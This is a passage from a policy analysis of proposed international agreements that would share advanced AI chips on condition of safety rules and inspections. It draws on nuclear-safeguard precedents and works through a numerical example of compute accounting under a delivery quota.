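The model failed in Iraq, which had joined the treaty. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly found Iraq's declared nuclear material in place at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium for a bomb elsewhere on the same site. Inspectors learned the scale of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. They also learned that the war had stopped a plan, made after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, to build a weapon with enriched uranium from Iraq's safeguarded reactor fuel,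 which France and the Soviet Union had supplied.

The IAEA responded to the secret programme with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. American law now discourages new nuclear agreements with states that do not apply the protocol, although the president can still pursue one by reporting to Congress on how it would serve American security. Nobody has found a comparable remedy for the seizure of material already delivered. A government that has decided to build a bomb is unlikely to honour a supplier's legal right to have the material returned.

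Governments can also waive the conditions for political reasons. In 2006 the US Congress exempted nuclear cooperation with India from some of them, although India had tested nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Harack and colleagues judge that AI agreements resembling earlier deals over sensitive technologies, such as civilian nuclear energy, are roughly as verifiable as those deals were. But ordinary reactor fuel is too weakly enriched for a bomb, so a nuclear supplier can share it and keep a veto over the steps that would make it dangerous. Chip suppliers lack this advantage because someone can misuse an H100 chip without altering it. The proposals for chips try to create a similar dividing line between safe and dangerous uses by limiting large training runs.

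### Who would get what

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states with approved AI regulation could import large numbers of advanced chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies offer other states a share in AI's benefits if they adopt common safety rules. Dennis and colleagues compare ways to share computing power, finished AI systems and money, but do not draft a treaty. They and others also discuss data centres that several states would own or use together.

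| Proposal | Who receives what | Conditions | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Compliant states may buy advanced chips in bulk | Rules for the largest AI projects; tracking of chips | A new International AI Agency | Imports stop until the state complies |
| Chips for Peace | Members, especially poorer ones, get AI access, computing power, training or cash | Safety rules at home; controls on supplies to non-members | A central organisation, other members and national intelligence services | Expulsion, and loss of chips and software |
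| Subsidised computing | Developers in poorer countries get cheaper chips or cloud time | Set by the funder; may include audits and reports | Auditors and cloud providers | The provider can end cloud access |
| Pooled data centre | Approved users get time on shared machines | Agreed by the members and intended users | The members, through a joint institution | The operator can end access, unless the host state has seized the site |

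#### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield models the agreement on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports. He would build it in four phases. Suppliers would first give each chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft. Random audits would follow, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any missing chip. Later chips would have built-in security features such as location checks. Suppliers would refuse chips to states outside the system only in the fourth phase.

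The International AI Agency would also help members use AI, just as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy. Belfield expects the AI agency to start without China and to rely at first on published documents and remote checks. He does not expect data-centre inspections soon, because the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model for comprehensive inspections.

The agreement would need only a few founding members, because most of the chip supply chain is in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks they would join partly to prevent a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers by leaving them unregulated.

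#### Chips for Peace

Under O'Keefe's plan, poorer members might receive no chips, despite its name. Possible benefits include cash, training, subsidised access to AI models, help adapting them to local needs, and computing capacity reserved for running them. States that gain most from AI would have to contribute, and recipients would help decide what they received.

This emphasis fits O'Keefe's main worry about sharing, that a recipient might undermine the agreement by leaving it and keeping the chips or model files. Cash and access to a model carry less of that risk, since neither gives the recipient chips that can train new models.

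Each member would write the common standards into its own law. Inspectors from the central organisation would check the results, members would review one another, and powerful states would use their own intelligence services. O'Keefe admits that nobody yet knows whether such checks can work at an acceptable cost.

#### Subsidies and shared machines

Dennis and colleagues doubt that leading AI states will often buy chips for other governments, because those states want the chips for themselves. They think subsidies for particular developers are more realistic. A cloud subsidy could pay for direct use of the hardware, which suits experts building new systems, or for ready-made tools that take less skill to use.

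Computing power alone may achieve little, because about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access and developers also need data and trained staff. Subsidies might be unnecessary if prices keep falling. In early 2025, a month of moderate use of one leading model cost about $18, or roughly 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia.

Dennis and colleagues cite CERN, the European physics laboratory where states jointly pay for particle accelerators, as a precedent for sharing machines. Harack and colleagues cite a precedent closer to national security, the European Coal and Steel Community, which put two industries essential for war under common institutions.

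Belfield proposes a much larger pool, in which the United States, its allies and leading AI companies would train the most advanced models together. Allies would contribute money, chip-making equipment, researchers and electricity. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners that paid more got more technology and earlier deliveries. He ranks this project above purely corporate or national ones for legitimacy and safety, but last for feasibility, and he rejects a joint project with China. His pool would therefore mostly serve countries that already have good access to American chips.

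Any shared pool of chips needs a site, and the host country gets special access to that site and extra reassurance that nobody is using the chips against it. A small neutral country may be less tempted than a major power to seize the site, but it may also be less able to protect it.

### A quota for one state

Suppose a state with no AI chips is offered 20,000 H100s, in five yearly deliveries of 4,000. In return, it accepts inspections by an international agency and promises not to train any model with more than 10^25 operations, about half of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 used.

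Before the first delivery, the state declares its data centre, its power supply and the organisations that will use the chips. Inspectors visit and install cameras. When the chips arrive, both sides count them and enter their serial numbers in a registry. From then on the inspectors do "compute accounting", Scher and Thiergart's term for checking the operator's records until too little unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden training run.

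At 40 per cent utilisation, the first 4,000 chips can do

(989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 31,536,000 × 4,000 ≈ 5 × 10^25 operations a year.

The limit is a fifth of the year's chip time, so the inspectors must account for more than 80 per cent of that time to rule out a breach. Once all 20,000 chips are running, the limit is 4 per cent of yearly capacity, and the inspectors must account for more than 96 per cent. A fixed training limit therefore gets harder to verify with every delivery. A cheat could also spread one training run over two years, so the inspectors would have to carry unexplained time forward from one year to the next.

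Now suppose the state has 8,000 chips, and its records account for only 75 per cent of their time over six months. The other 25 per cent would be enough for about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, over the limit. The chips may have stood idle or the records may be incomplete, so this does not prove a breach. But power meters show that the chips were busy. The agency asks to repeat some of the declared work and interview the engineers. The government refuses these requests for one hall of the data centre, which it says the army uses.

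The inspectors can then report only that they cannot confirm compliance. Under Belfield's plan, such a report would probably stop imports, because a state may import only if the agency has found it compliant. Expulsion under Chips for Peace could take longer, and O'Keefe does not say who would decide or how much proof they would need.

If the suppliers cancel the last three deliveries, the state does not receive 12,000 of the chips. It keeps the other 8,000, which can do about 10^26 operations a year, ten times the training limit. It can also expel the inspectors and keep any forbidden model it has already trained. As with any outright sale, the suppliers can recover little of what they have transferred.

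A state that waited until after the fifth delivery to break the agreement would have nothing left to lose under it, so a quota with a final delivery encourages cheating at the end. Suppliers could avoid this by making the quota renewable, with each new delivery depending on past compliance. If the 8,000 chips were instead in a data centre run by the agency in a neutral country, the agency could cut the state off within hours. But the state would then depend on foreigners for all its computing power, which many receivers want to avoid.

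### Resupply as leverage

Belfield argues that suppliers would have lasting influence because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. He says the chips go out of date within years or even months, so a state that wants to compete must keep buying them.

Reactor exporters also have influence through fuel. Operators of the most common type of reactor replace about a third of the fuel every 18 to 24 months, and without new fuel the plant eventually stops. Chips need no refuelling and few seem to fail each year, so a chip embargo would take effect much more slowly than a fuel embargo.

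The state loses its position relative to others. The B300, which Nvidia released about three years after the H100, has 3.4 times the H100's TPP, so 10,000 H100s have the same TPP as about 2,900 B300s. A few years without deliveries would badly hurt a company that wanted to train leading models.

Withholding new chips would barely affect an army that uses its chips to run an existing planning model, because the old chips would do the same work as before. The threat to withhold them therefore works much better against receivers that want to compete commercially than against those that want chips for a fixed military purpose, which is a serious weakness for a sender worried mainly about misuse.

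Belfield's "months" also looks too short. Chinese companies placed large orders for H200s when Nvidia was already selling the newer Blackwell chips, so they evidently expected the older chip to stay useful.

Chip suppliers have less competition than nuclear suppliers. Belfield notes that each type of dual-use nuclear equipment under international control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A state that loses a nuclear fuel supplier may find another or use its stockpile for a while, but it would struggle to replace Nvidia as a chip supplier.

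The threat of expulsion works only if suppliers also refuse to sell chips to states outside the agreement. The United States approved H200 sales to Chinese companies although China had joined no agreement and accepted no international inspections. If a state can buy chips without joining, it has little reason to accept limits on training, and a member that cheats has less to fear from expulsion.

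### Power and unequal duties

States outside the supply chain could see an agreement run by a few chip-producing countries as a cartel that sells only to obedient customers. Belfield expects critics to call his plan arrogant. He replies that American export controls already affect the whole world, and that his agreement would at least give excluded states a way to regain access.

That reply is fair for states such as Malaysia, whose buyers now need American licences. It is much weaker for the many countries whose buyers don't need them, since certification would be a new barrier there. O'Keefe hopes that formal procedures would restrain the most powerful members and that recipients would help draft the rules. The United States made its main chip decisions of 2025 and 2026 alone, which suggests that it would not easily give up the freedom to act alone.

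The Non-Proliferation Treaty also divides its members into five recognised nuclear powers and everyone else. Dennis and colleagues write that the resulting inequalities are increasingly contentious. Chip agreements could repeat the problem, because the main penalty is losing imports, which hardly threatens the country whose companies design the chips. Monitoring could also stop poorer countries from using shared computing power to pursue their own goals.

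O'Keefe and Belfield both respond that supplier countries would also have to regulate their own AI developers. O'Keefe concedes that a government may be lenient with its leading companies and may find it even harder to regulate its own AI projects. Suppliers and recipients would have roughly equal duties only if inspectors could examine a data centre in Virginia on the same terms as one in Nairobi. Neither proposal explains what would happen if the United States refused.

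### Added risk and broken promises

Sharing may make the world more dangerous even if every recipient is honest. Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that technology transfers can intensify a race by giving a lagging state a better chance of winning it. But a state that trusts the leaders to share their gains has less reason to race. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the leaders share. Money and medical applications do little to help a state catch up, whereas thousands of chips might help a lot.

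One proposal is to start with low-risk help, such as internet infrastructure and AI applications for development, while governments discuss more ambitious plans. This is sensible, but it postpones decisions about sharing chips and offers little to countries that want to build their own AI systems.

Receiving countries have good reasons to doubt these promises. Rich countries have long had a United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, but only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded it in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. Wiaterek and Snoeij give the example of space exploration, which was meant to benefit all humankind but has left poorer countries behind. A country that planned its hospitals or schools around promised computing power and did not receive it could end up worse off than if it had been offered nothing.

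A treaty is harder to abandon than a licensing policy, but a later government can still withdraw from it or deliver late. Early delivery protects the receiver better than any treaty clause, but it leaves the sender more exposed. Small yearly deliveries limit what either side can lose at once, and may be the most that two governments that distrust each other can agree on.

### What governments have taken up

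No treaty like the Secure Chips Agreement or Chips for Peace seems to be in force in late 2026. The closest United Nations initiative is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which member states agreed to set up in 2024. Dennis and colleagues suggest it could host talks on sharing AI's benefits, but it has no inspectors and no chips to distribute.

National offers have been modest or vague. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million through a partnership to train people and widen access to AI in developing countries. If each chip costs $25,000, as Burga assumes, the whole pledge would buy only 4,000 H100s, the same number as in one delivery in the example. China's Global AI Governance Initiative names shared benefits as a principle and promises help with infrastructure.

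Pooling has gone further, though mainly within rich countries. The European Union and participating states jointly fund supercomputers through EuroHPC, and the United States and Britain have national programmes for their own researchers. Dennis and colleagues warn that such programmes may widen the gap with poorer countries.

Parts of Belfield's first three phases are taking shape without a treaty. Nvidia is tracking some of its customers' chips, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to detect diversion. Belfield called diversion relatively small, but Epoch AI's later estimate of smuggling makes a registry and audits look more urgent than he suggested.

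The American arrangement with the United Arab Emirates is the closest existing counterpart to a nuclear cooperation agreement, because it gives named buyers easier access to chips in return for controls on how they use them. A nuclear cooperation agreement, however, specifies which acts would let the United States demand its material back. BIS has not said publicly what record of compliance G42 would need to renew its exemption.
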